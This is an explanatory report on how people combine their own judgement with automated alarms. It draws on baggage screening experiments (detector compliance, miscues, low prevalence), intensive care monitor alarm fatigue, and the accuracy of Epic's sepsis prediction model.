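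### What an ideal team could achieve

An operator usually has evidence of their own, so the best decision combines it with the detector's. If the two sources err independently and the detector passes on all its evidence, the sensitivity of an ideal team is

team d′ = √(detector d′² + operator d′²).

The squares come from Pythagoras' theorem. If we plot each bag on a graph, with the detector's evidence on one axis and the operator's on the other, dangerous and harmless bags form two clouds of points. Their centres are 2.15 apart on the detector's axis and 2.0 apart on the operator's, so the distance between them is √(2.15² + 2.0²), or about 2.9. If threats and harmless bags were equally common and the threshold were halfway between the clouds, the team would be right about 93% of the time, compared with 86% for a detector with a d′ of 2.15 alone and 84% for the operator alone.

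A detector that only raises an alarm or stays silent cannot reach this ceiling, because the operator cannot tell a borderline alarm from an obvious one. To account for the lost information, Meyer and Kuchar subtract 0.3 × detector d′ × operator d′ inside the square root. This lowers the best possible result from about 2.9 to 2.7, assuming designers choose the detector's threshold to suit the team.

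To get the most from such a detector, the operator needs a different threshold for images with an alarm than for images without one. For an operator with a d′ of 2.0, an alarm from the simulated detector should lower the threshold c by 1.19, and silence should raise it by 0.66. Each figure is the natural logarithm of the detector's multiplier (10.7 for an alarm, 0.27 for silence) divided by the operator's d′. These are the ideal values of compliance and reliance on silence for this team. Prevalence and the relative harm of misses and false alarms move both thresholds by the same amount.

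If threats and harmless bags are equally common and both errors equally serious, the two thresholds work as follows:

| | Threats the operator finds | Harmless bags the operator flags |
|---|---|---|
| Images with an alarm | 99% | 57% |
| Images without an alarm | 63% | 5% |
| All images | 90% | 9% |

The operator requires less evidence to report a threat when the alarm sounds than when it doesn't, and catches more threats with fewer false alarms than when working alone. The operator and machine together have a d′ of about 2.6.

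An operator and a detector gain most from working together when they are about equally good. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that if each has a d′ of 1, the team can reach about 1.3. If the detector's d′ is 2 and the operator's is still 1, the team can reach at most 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing. In such an unequal team, a small error in how much weight the operator gives the detector can make the team perform worse than its better member. Errors that the operator and detector share reduce the real gains further.

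These calculations cover only detection. Even a weak detector may be worth having if it saves the operator effort, and an experienced operator may use its alarms for other purposes, such as keeping track of a changing situation.

### How far people fall short

In experiments, people usually do better with a good machine's advice, but by much less than they could. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), 113 people in three experiments judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. On some trials they first saw the judgement of an aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers told them this figure and, after every trial, whether their answer was correct.

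With "orange" counted as the target, people working alone had hit rates of 82–83% and false alarm rates of 13–14%. With the aid, their hit rates rose to 89–90% and their false alarm rates fell to 8–10%. Their sensitivity (d′) rose by about 0.5, but an ideal team would have scored about 1.0 higher still. They would even have done better by copying the aid. In two of the experiments, the aid also reported how strong its evidence was, which should have shown people when to doubt it, but they did no better than those who saw only its yes-or-no answer. Awarding points for correct answers also made little difference.

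Bartlett and McCarley described the shortfall by comparing the results with several simple strategies. In one, the operator settles every disagreement with the aid by flipping a coin. In another, called probability matching, the operator defers to the aid at random, with a probability equal to its accuracy. People's sensitivity came closest to what probability matching would produce, but they may not have followed that strategy, because the thresholds they used after each kind of advice did not fit it.

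Results were worse in a more realistic task. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) asked people to look for a knife in coloured X-ray images of bags, again with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Participants' performance most closely matched the coin-flip strategy, the least efficient one the researchers considered. The result was similar in all three experiments, which varied when the advice appeared, how certain people were about what the target looked like, and how common targets were.

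The screener with a d′ of 2.0 is right 84% of the time when threats and harmless bags are equally common. Always following a 93%-accurate aid would raise that to 93%, and combining its yes-or-no advice ideally with the screener's own judgement would raise it to about 95%. If the screener instead flips a coin at every disagreement, 88.5% of the decisions will be right, which is better than the screener would do alone but worse than the aid would.

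Better aids do not necessarily fix this. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when people had most to gain from following the aid. Meyer and Kuchar find a similar pattern in earlier studies, where people moved their thresholds in the right direction after a warning but generally not far enough, and some kept responding to warnings unrelated to the true state of the system. They treated good and bad advice too much alike, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's sense.

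All this evidence comes from people who knew, or could learn, how good the aid was. It suggests that giving operators an accuracy figure is a weak remedy, at least when they must work out for themselves what the figure means for each decision.

### Three detectors and 122 screeners

Professional screeners also discount alarms, and how much depends on how often the alarms are false. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on a simulated search for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, with explosives detectors that they could overrule. A trained person can recognise a complete bomb's wires, detonator and power source, but a bare explosive often looks like a harmless organic lump.

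The researchers compared three detectors. One resembled the equipment then in use at checkpoints. Another was about as good at telling explosives from harmless material but had a stricter threshold, so it raised fewer alarms of both kinds. The last represented a policy of switching on the standard detector for only a quarter of bags. CASRA gives the following figures, from which the d′ values follow:

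| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Predictive value | Alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 28% |
| Stricter threshold | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 32% |

Screeners' compliance depended on how often alarms were true (predictive value), not on what share of explosives the detector caught (sensitivity). They acted on about the same share of alarms from the standard detector as from the one that missed four in five explosives, because about 30% of each detector's alarms were true.

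Screeners made many errors even though their compliance of 28% nearly matched the alarms' predictive value of 0.3. With the standard detector, they ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms stop acting on alarms, including true ones. Hospital staff face a similar problem called alarm fatigue.

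The screeners acted on true alarms more often than on false ones, so they were not ignoring alarms at random. They also cleared most of the standard detector's false alarms, so the final rate of needless searches was similar with all three detectors. They found 79–88% of the complete bombs, far more than the two less alarm-prone detectors found by themselves. Their checking was useful where they could recognise the threat, but it did most harm with bare explosives, where they had little evidence of their own and the detector's evidence was worth more.

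The extent to which the cry-wolf effect was a mistake depends on how screeners' decisions are judged. Screeners were right to treat an alarm from the standard detector as weaker evidence, because it multiplies the odds of an explosive by only 4.3, compared with 12 for the detector with the stricter threshold. A screener who could barely recognise bare explosives and wanted only to be right as often as possible would also have dismissed many true alarms. But in aviation security a miss is far worse than a search, so dismissing half of the true alarms is a serious failure.

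The experiment may understate the problem. Its predictive values imply that roughly one image in eleven contained an explosive. At the 1–2% prevalence typical of checkpoints, only 4–8% of the standard detector's alarms would be true. Detectors have improved, and CASRA expected CT-based systems to bring false alarm rates below 5%. But even with a hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 5%, only about 15–26% of alarms would be true at that prevalence.

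Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions about alarms when the predictive value is below 0.5. CASRA advises sending every bag that sets off such an alarm to secondary search, which it considers feasible without extra staff if the detector flags about 5% of bags. Below 0.5, an alarm is more likely to be false than true, so an operator who goes with the likelier answer will tend to dismiss it. Dismissal may still be the wrong decision, because that also depends on how serious it is to miss a threat compared with searching a harmless bag.

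### Why people miss rare targets

People miss more threats when threats are rare, even when they search without a detector. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes Wolfe and colleagues' first experiment on this, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have found the same effect in radiologists and American airport screeners, and it has proved hard to reduce.

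People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because they raise their threshold for reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People demanded much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, but their sensitivity, measured by d′, did not change reliably. The shift in threshold did not differ measurably between professionals and novices. Because d′ is an imperfect measure for X-ray images, the sensitivity finding is less secure for baggage than for simpler displays. The average size of the shift is also uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

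A leading explanation involves two thresholds. One is how much evidence a person needs before calling an object a target, and the other is how long they search before giving up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking research, supports the role of the second threshold. It reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and answer "nothing there" sooner. A person who stops early may never look at the threat, and judging objects more carefully won't make up for that.

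Some of this shift follows from the rule for the best threshold. When prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, a person with a d′ of 2.0 who wanted only to be right as often as possible would move their threshold so far that they missed 90% of targets. But if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at 1% prevalence would be the same as at 50% with both errors equally bad, and the person would miss only 16% of targets.

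Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in experiments where people were told after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all this feedback confirms that an empty image was empty, and people may come to expect that answer. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect in workplaces where people rarely learn whether they were right. Feedback can also have the opposite effect when targets are common. Wolfe and colleagues inserted short blocks with many targets and feedback among long blocks with few targets and no feedback, and people remained more willing to report a target afterwards.

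A detector divides bags into two groups with very different threat prevalence. With the detector simulated in 2025 and threats in 3% of all bags, 25% of the bags with an alarm contain a threat, compared with 0.8% of those without one. If people adjust to each group separately, alarms should partly counteract the low-prevalence effect in the bags they mark, but the effect should get worse in the other bags, which contain a quarter of the threats.

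## Checking a marked X-ray image

A bag is more likely to contain a threat when a checkpoint alarm marks an object in its X-ray image. The screener then has to judge that object and search the rest of the bag. A screener who judges the marked object well may still search the rest poorly, because examining that object leaves less time and attention for the others.

### From the frame to the search table

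On machines that show a bag from two angles, the explosives detector draws a coloured frame around material that might be explosive. CT scanners show the region in a different colour instead. Each manufacturer chooses its own colours and transparency, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026), so the same bag can look quite different on two scanners. The detector analyses only material, so a mark does not mean it has identified a bomb. One image can have several marks. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019) shows a bag with three frames, one around an explosive and two around harmless objects.

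The screener tries to identify the marked object and looks in and around it for parts of a bomb, such as a triggering device or wires. If the first view is unclear, another may help. In one of CASRA's examples, a knife is hard to recognise from the main angle but much easier from the side. On a CT scanner, the screener can rotate the bag, step through it in thin slices or, on some models, display the marked region by itself. Displaying only that region removes clutter, but it also hides the rest of the bag while it is in use.

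Many airports allow screeners 15 seconds to check an image, but they often need much less. In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, the typical response to an image with a bomb took a little over 3 seconds.

If the screener dismisses the alarm and finds nothing else, the passenger gets the bag back. If the screener upholds it, a colleague takes over at the search table. In *Alarm Resolution Capability Management*, a presentation from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), Chan (2019) divides this work into four steps. Staff find and sample the item that caused the alarm, analyse its material, decide whether it is a threat, and then clear the bag or refuse it entry.

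The European Commission's 2015 regulation also required staff to reject a bag or screen it again if the screener could not tell whether it contained a prohibited article, so doubt was a reason to uphold an alarm. Staff had to take out any item too dense to see through and screen it separately.

### A frame around the wrong object

A miscue is an alarm that marks the wrong place while a real target lies elsewhere in the same image. Suppose an explosives detector marks a harmless object in a bag that also contains a knife. This counts as an ordinary false alarm in the detector's statistics because the bag contains no bomb. But it is more dangerous in practice, because a screener who correctly dismisses the alarm may also clear the bag, which would be a serious mistake.

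In their 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues examined whether miscues make screeners overlook weapons. They tested 112 professional screeners from one international airport and analysed the results of 99, after excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six with incomplete data. Each screener judged 534 images from two-angle machines, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. They randomly divided the screeners into three groups. The simulated detector marked the same share of bombs and made the same number of wrong alarms for each group, but the wrong alarms fell on different bags.

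| Wrong alarms in the group | Bombs marked | On harmless bags | On bags with a gun | On bags with a knife | Bombs screeners found | Trust in the detector (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 48 of 64 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 93% | 2.9 |
| Miscues only | 48 of 64 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 92% | 3.0 |
| Both kinds | 48 of 64 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 90% | 3.0 |

Before starting, the screeners learned the detector's hit and false alarm rates and practised on 66 images with feedback. They also knew that a wrong alarm might appear in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere in it, but they didn't know how often this would happen.

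Screeners in all three groups upheld correct alarms far more often than wrong ones. The detector marked only 75% of the bombs, but the screeners found at least 90%, so they must have found at least 60% of the bombs it missed. The small differences between the groups in bombs found were not statistically reliable.

Screeners who saw miscues, with or without ordinary false alarms, missed more knives than those who saw only false alarms. Miss rates for knives varied by about eight percentage points across the groups. For guns, which are larger and vary less in shape, the only reliable difference was that screeners who saw both kinds of error found fewer than those who saw only false alarms. Response times did not differ reliably between the groups, so haste is an unlikely explanation.

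Misplaced trust in the alarms does not explain the missed knives either. In the group with miscues only, every wrong alarm appeared in a bag with a weapon, so a screener who noticed this could have treated a frame around a harmless object as proof of a gun or knife elsewhere in the bag. These screeners were the least likely to accept a wrong alarm, yet they found fewer knives than the group whose wrong alarms gave no information about weapons. An operator can judge an alarm correctly and still do worse for having seen it, because the mark directs attention before the operator judges it.

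Trust ratings did not reveal the problem. The screeners completed a 12-item questionnaire after the task, and their average ratings stayed near 3 out of 7 whichever errors they had seen. They may have based their ratings on how well the detector found bombs, which was the same in every group.

A miscue could do this harm in at least two ways. The frame may draw the screener's eyes away from the knife, so that the screener never looks at it. Or the screener may feel the job is done after checking the frame and stop searching too soon. Researchers have found the second pattern in other searches, where people who find one target often miss another that looks different. Huegli and colleagues did not track eye movements, so they could not tell the two apart. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes an eye-tracking study of how screeners search when software marks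 guns and knives, which may help settle the question, but it gives no results.

Earlier experiments found larger effects than the 2025 experiment did. In 2005 Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan had students look for knives in grey X-ray images with an automated aid, and the students missed most of the knives when the aid marked something else. Studies of breast cancer screening in 2004 and 2017 also found that radiologists did worse when software marked the wrong spot. The 2025 experiment used colour images, which may have weakened the effect by making knives stand out. Its detector was also looking for explosives, so an aid for one kind of target made people worse at finding another.

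The spread at a real checkpoint could be larger or smaller than eight points. In the experiment, half of the knife images had a miscue in one group and a quarter in another. If a detector with a 7% false alarm rate is equally likely to give a false alarm on bags with and without knives, only about 7% of knife bags will have a miscue, and the average loss would be much smaller. But 24% of the test images contained a prohibited article, compared with 2–4% at checkpoints, and Huegli and colleagues expect each miscue to do more harm when targets are rare. The experiment provides no way to tell which of these effects is larger. The researchers still considered the risk serious enough to recommend sending every bag with an explosives alarm to secondary search.

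### Bombs inside laptops and kettles

The screeners in the 2025 study did well with bombs partly because they could see the components. An electronic device can hide those components among its own battery and wiring. Huegli and colleagues studied this harder task in 2022 because European rules let airports with good enough detectors leave laptops in passengers' bags. That speeds up the queue but gives the screener a more cluttered image.

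The researchers tested 100 professional screeners and analysed the results of 98, about half of whom had been in the job for less than a year. All the bombs, guns and knives were inside notebook computers or other everyday electronic devices, such as kettles and conference speakerphones. One group saw the devices in separate trays and had no detector. A second group also saw them in separate trays, but with a detector that marked 12 of the 16 bombs. The third group had the same detector but saw the devices inside packed bags.

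When the devices were in trays, screeners with the detector found more bombs than those without it. Much of that benefit disappeared when the devices were in bags. The bottom row of the table combines the published rates for marked and unmarked bombs.

| | Device in a tray | Device in a bag |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms dismissed | 87% | 92% |
| Unmarked bombs missed | 60% | 82% |
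| All bombs found | about 54% | about 39% |

The detector alone would have found 75% of the bombs. Screeners therefore missed more bombs by dismissing true alarms than they added by finding unmarked ones. In the packed bags, they dismissed between six and seven of the 12 marked bombs on average and found fewer than one of the four unmarked ones. Dismissing true alarms is known as the cry-wolf effect, while missing unmarked bombs comes from relying too much on the detector when it marks nothing. The same screeners did both, so it is misleading to say that they trusted the detector too much or too little.

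The rates also suggest that clutter made screeners more reluctant to call a bag suspicious but had little effect on their ability to tell bombs from harmless devices. On marked images, the implied sensitivity (d′) was about 1.3 for both trays and bags. On unmarked images, it was about 1.1 for trays and 1.0 for bags. The threshold c differed much more, rising from about 0.5 for trays to 0.8 for bags on marked images, and from 0.8 to 1.4 on unmarked ones. Screeners may also have stopped searching packed bags sooner, which would lower both hits and false alarms and look like a higher threshold. This calculation is rough because it uses group averages, and the difference in false alarms on marked images was not statistically reliable. If it is right, clearer instructions about when to refer a bag could help screeners catch some of the bombs they missed because of clutter, even with the same eyesight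 and the same detector.

Among the 59 screeners who completed the questionnaire, trust ratings again had no reliable correlation with compliance (−0.11) or with reliance on silence (0.14).

The detector did not affect how well screeners found guns and knives, which Huegli and colleagues took as a good sign for screeners' attention. But they had placed no frames on images with a gun or knife, so their experiment did not test miscues. The later experiment included miscues and found that they harmed detection.

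In both experiments, X-ray specialists placed the frames by hand to produce realistic error rates. A real detector's errors depend on the materials in the bag, and screeners may learn to recognise some of these errors. The simulated rates were also based on two-angle machines. CT-based detectors raise fewer false alarms, which should mean fewer miscues and a smaller cry-wolf effect. But they also miss fewer explosives, so screeners might rely even more on the absence of an alarm.

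Three-dimensional images may help screeners check cluttered bags. In an experiment that CASRA summarises, 51 professional screeners of checked baggage judged 256 bags, half of which contained a bomb. One group saw each bag from two fixed angles, while the other saw images of the same quality that they could rotate and look through in slices. The screeners with three-dimensional images found more bombs, with no reliable difference in false alarms, and the advantage mattered most in cluttered bags. They took longer mainly on cluttered bags without a bomb. None of them had used three-dimensional images at work before, so practice might increase the benefit.

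In an older comparison, Isenschmid, Hättenschwiler and colleagues (2019) found no difference in d′ between two- and three-dimensional images of checked bags. CASRA notes that poorer image quality may have reduced the benefit of three-dimensional images in earlier work. Screeners did better than with either type of image alone when they used three-dimensional images and followed a set protocol for resolving alarms, which suggests that a fixed way of checking can matter as much as the type of image. Officers at Long Beach Airport in California already follow a protocol of this kind, according to TSA's *Checked baggage inspection system Long Beach Airport*. When the detector flags a checked bag, an officer in another location reviews the image and either clears the bag or sends it for a physical inspection.

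### Experts and novices

A detector can improve a screener's results only where it provides something the screener lacks. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) compared 30 certified screeners, who had up to three years' experience, with 31 students who had none. Both groups looked for guns and knives in grey images, half of which contained a weapon. Half of each group worked alone. The others had an aid with three settings, which they could change at any time: no help, a frame around the whole bag, or a frame around the suspected object. The aid was right 75% of the time. It always gave an alarm when there was a weapon in the bag, but it sometimes marked the wrong place or gave an alarm when there was no weapon.

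| | Screeners alone | Screeners with aid | Students alone | Students with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Weapons correctly located | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Self-confidence (1–10) | 7.7 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

The aid improved students' detection sensitivity (d′) and helped them locate weapons, but they still performed well below the screeners. The screeners' gains on both measures were too small to be reliable. The evidence that students benefited more than screeners is stronger for locating weapons than for d′, where the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

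However, the aid did lower the professionals' threshold for referring a bag. Judging from the figures, their hit rate rose from about 76% to 84% and their false alarm rate from about 6% to 9%. An airport might welcome that trade-off, since missing a threat is much worse than searching a bag unnecessarily, but it could perhaps get the same result by telling screeners to refer more bags.

The screeners appeared to follow the aid more than the students did. They agreed with 76% of its alarms, against 58% for students, and with 96% of its "no target" messages, against 88%. The researchers suggest that screeners used the aid to confirm decisions they had already reached, while students used it as a guide, but they did not ask participants how they used it. A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that screeners were more often right even without the aid. The aid never missed a weapon,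 so every bag it passed was harmless. Working alone, screeners cleared about 94% of harmless bags and students about 89%, close to the rates at which each group agreed with the aid's "no target" messages.

On average, the screeners and the students chose similar levels of help from the aid, even though the screeners were much more confident and Patton found that people use automation less when they are surer of themselves. Three of the 15 screeners with access to the aid never switched it on. The two groups' trust ratings did not differ reliably. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

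Expertise also depends on the target. The professionals had little to gain from help with guns and knives, whose shapes they knew well. In the 2020 experiment with three explosives detectors, Hügli and colleagues found that a good detector helped screeners most with the targets they detected poorly on their own and felt less confident about. A professional can therefore be an expert on knives but close to a novice on a bare explosive or a bomb inside a laptop.

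The 2019 results are also dated in one respect, because software that marks guns and knives was then still in trials at airports. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) now publishes a list of such systems that meet its standard. The first notification on the list dates from January 2026. Real systems can miss weapons, but the aid in the experiment never did, so the results cannot show how screeners will behave when the software fails to mark one.

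Training reduces how much screeners need an aid to detect threats. A study of 5,717 screeners at more than 70 airports, cited by CASRA, found that computer-based training greatly improved detection, with most of the gain in roughly the first 50 hours. Learning to decide efficiently takes longer. Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2024) reported that new screeners needed about six months on the job to solve problems about as well as experienced colleagues. Until then, they more often searched slowly or left the decision to somebody else. This slows the checkpoint, but it is safer than dismissing an alarm they cannot explain.

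## Monitor alarms and early warnings in intensive care

Intensive care staff can check a monitor alarm immediately against the patient and other signals, just as a baggage screener who cannot explain an alarm can have the bag opened. Staff have no such direct check on a prediction that the patient will deteriorate in the coming hours.

### Checking a monitor alarm

An asystole alarm means the patient's heart may have stopped. The monitor raises it after five or six seconds without a heartbeat in the electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity. If the heart has stopped, the pressure in the arteries falls to nearly zero. A steady pulse from the oxygen sensor, or a heartbeat visible in another ECG lead (a view of the heart from different electrodes), shows that the alarm is false.

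Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, used rules like these to judge 12,671 heart rhythm alarms from five adult intensive care units in San Francisco, and 88.8% were false. One patient with a weak ECG signal produced 45% of the alarms, but even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too. The false share was 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, 67% for asystole and 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm. In Lee and See's terms, a nurse who hurries more for a ventricular fibrillation alarm than for a ventricular bradycardia alarm has good functional specificity.

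A nurse who checks only the screen can mistake a patient's movement for a lethal heart rhythm. Movements such as brushing teeth can imitate one in six of the seven ECG leads, and the bedside monitors displayed only two. Looking at the patient would usually show whether the rhythm was real.

Many true alarms needed no treatment. Alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, went off 3,861 times that month. The researchers counted 168 true ones, leaving out one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

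### Correct alarms that need no action

The San Francisco monitors sounded 187 audible alarms per bed per day in March 2013. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* (Tronstad, Flaws and colleagues, 2023) recorded a new monitor alarm every 88 seconds at each occupied bed in an Australian unit in October 2019, or about 980 a day. Staff acted on 5% of them. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues, 2024) found averages of 123 to 157 alarms per bed per day in four Berlin units in the winter of 2020–21. These totals are hard to compare because hospitals set different alarm limits and researchers count different things. In San Francisco, counting silent on-screen messages too would raise the daily figure from 187 to about 1,250.

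An alarm is false if it misreports the patient's condition, and non-actionable if it requires no treatment. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, cite studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable. They define an alarm as actionable only if staff must act to counteract a physical deterioration. Examining the patient or reattaching a sensor does not count, so even a "non-actionable" alarm can require a trip to the bedside.

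For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital and reviewed the alarms. In intensive care, 76% of alarms about a patient's condition were correct, but only 13% were actionable. For heart rate alarms, the figures were 95% and 1%. Better sensors would hardly reduce the number of useless heart rate alarms, but limits suited to each patient might. Drew and colleagues describe a patient with a persistent irregular rhythm whose heart rate stayed around the default limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

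### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is desensitisation to alarms, which makes staff respond late, inadequately or not at all. They may silence an alarm from the central station without checking the patient, or switch it off permanently. Drew and colleagues describe a death that the American press reported in 2010. The patient's low heart rate alarm had sounded several times before the heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing it.

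Bonafide and colleagues measured how long nurses outside a patient's room took to enter or look in after an alarm. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
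|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The typical response in intensive care took ten times as long after 80 or more such alarms as after fewer than 30, although the 80-or-more group contained only 27 alarms. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. Fatigue could explain this, but so could workload, which Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to take into account. A nurse who has just examined the patient may also know why the alarm keeps sounding, in which case a slow response could be sensible.

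According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, a later video study by Bonafide's group found that nurses responded fastest early in a shift, when they had only one patient, when the alarm signalled a lethal rhythm, and when an earlier alarm had required them to intervene. The faster responses early in a shift suggest tiredness, but the last two findings are what one would expect of people who adjust to the evidence.

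Staff may also keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms when the total number of alarms rises. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, a study of three Swedish hospitals, reports that staff typically confirmed the most serious alarms in 11 seconds and less serious ones in 132. Response time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour for the most serious alarms, but for about every five extra alarms an hour for less serious ones. However, confirming an alarm on a monitor does not prove that anyone examined the patient.

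Nurses who wait before responding to an alarm often find that it stops on its own, which makes the habit hard to break. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 clinical alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Designers could make the monitor wait 30 seconds before sounding, but this would also delay the alarms that matter.

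Training seems to help a little. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classes a response as ineffective if a nurse silences, delays, ignores or deactivates an alarm without investigating its cause. In the intensive care units it covers, the share of ineffective responses fell from 61% to 53% after nurses received the manual. Cutting useless alarms is a more obvious remedy, but Klopfenstein and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether this reduces fatigue.

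### When there is nothing to see yet

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality, so hospitals have a strong reason to want a warning before the signs are obvious.

A normal blood test now does not disprove a forecast that a patient will develop sepsis tonight. Waiting would test the forecast but put the patient at risk. Giving antibiotics is safer if the forecast is right, but if the patient then stays well, staff cannot tell whether the antibiotics prevented sepsis or the patient was never going to develop it.

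Suppose software flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Clinicians treat all 100 and prevent half of the cases. Ninety patients stay well, 10 because of the treatment and 80 because they were never in danger. Crediting the treatment with all 90 makes the software look perfect, while counting all 90 as false alarms makes only 10% of the warnings seem true, when the real figure was 20%. Because staff cannot tell which patients the treatment protected, they cannot learn from experience when to doubt the software.

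The way researchers identify sepsis can hide the software's errors too. A common definition requires signs of organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, which researchers infer from clinicians' orders for cultures and antibiotics. A mistaken warning may prompt those orders and then count as correct. Hospitals can avoid this by first running the software without showing its scores to staff.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

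Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that calculates a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. An alert raised the probability of sepsis only from 7% to about 12%. The model scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it 63% of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.63), compared with 50% by chance. It was even less useful as a second opinion. Wong, Otles and colleagues found that it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics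 in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. But a low threshold should also produce fewer misses, and the model missed two-thirds of the cases. The AUC does not depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a study of about 11,500 patients that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis.

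The two sides also disagreed about what to count as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis on its own terms but considers a definition based on billing codes too imprecise. Later tests of the model gave widely different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital therefore could not tell from another hospital's result how much its own staff should trust the alerts.

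Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82–0.92, compared with 0.65–0.84 for the original. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, up from 7–14% with the original. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

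The new version gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At one site, this removed 30% of the cases.

The apparent burden of alerts depends on how one counts them. If each patient counts once, between one in four and one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. If every high score counts as an alert, and an alert is correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number but does not make the rest more accurate.

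*From Sentiment to Signal* recommends starting with the number of alerts staff agree to handle and setting the alert threshold to match. In its example, software scores each patient in a 20-bed unit six times daily, producing 120 scores a day. If 5% of scores trigger an alert, staff receive six alerts a day, and if only 20% of alerts are useful, about five of the six are not. A team that will accept no more than two alerts a day needs a threshold that only 1.7% of scores exceed. This keeps alerts within the time staff have to check them, but the higher threshold may miss more cases.

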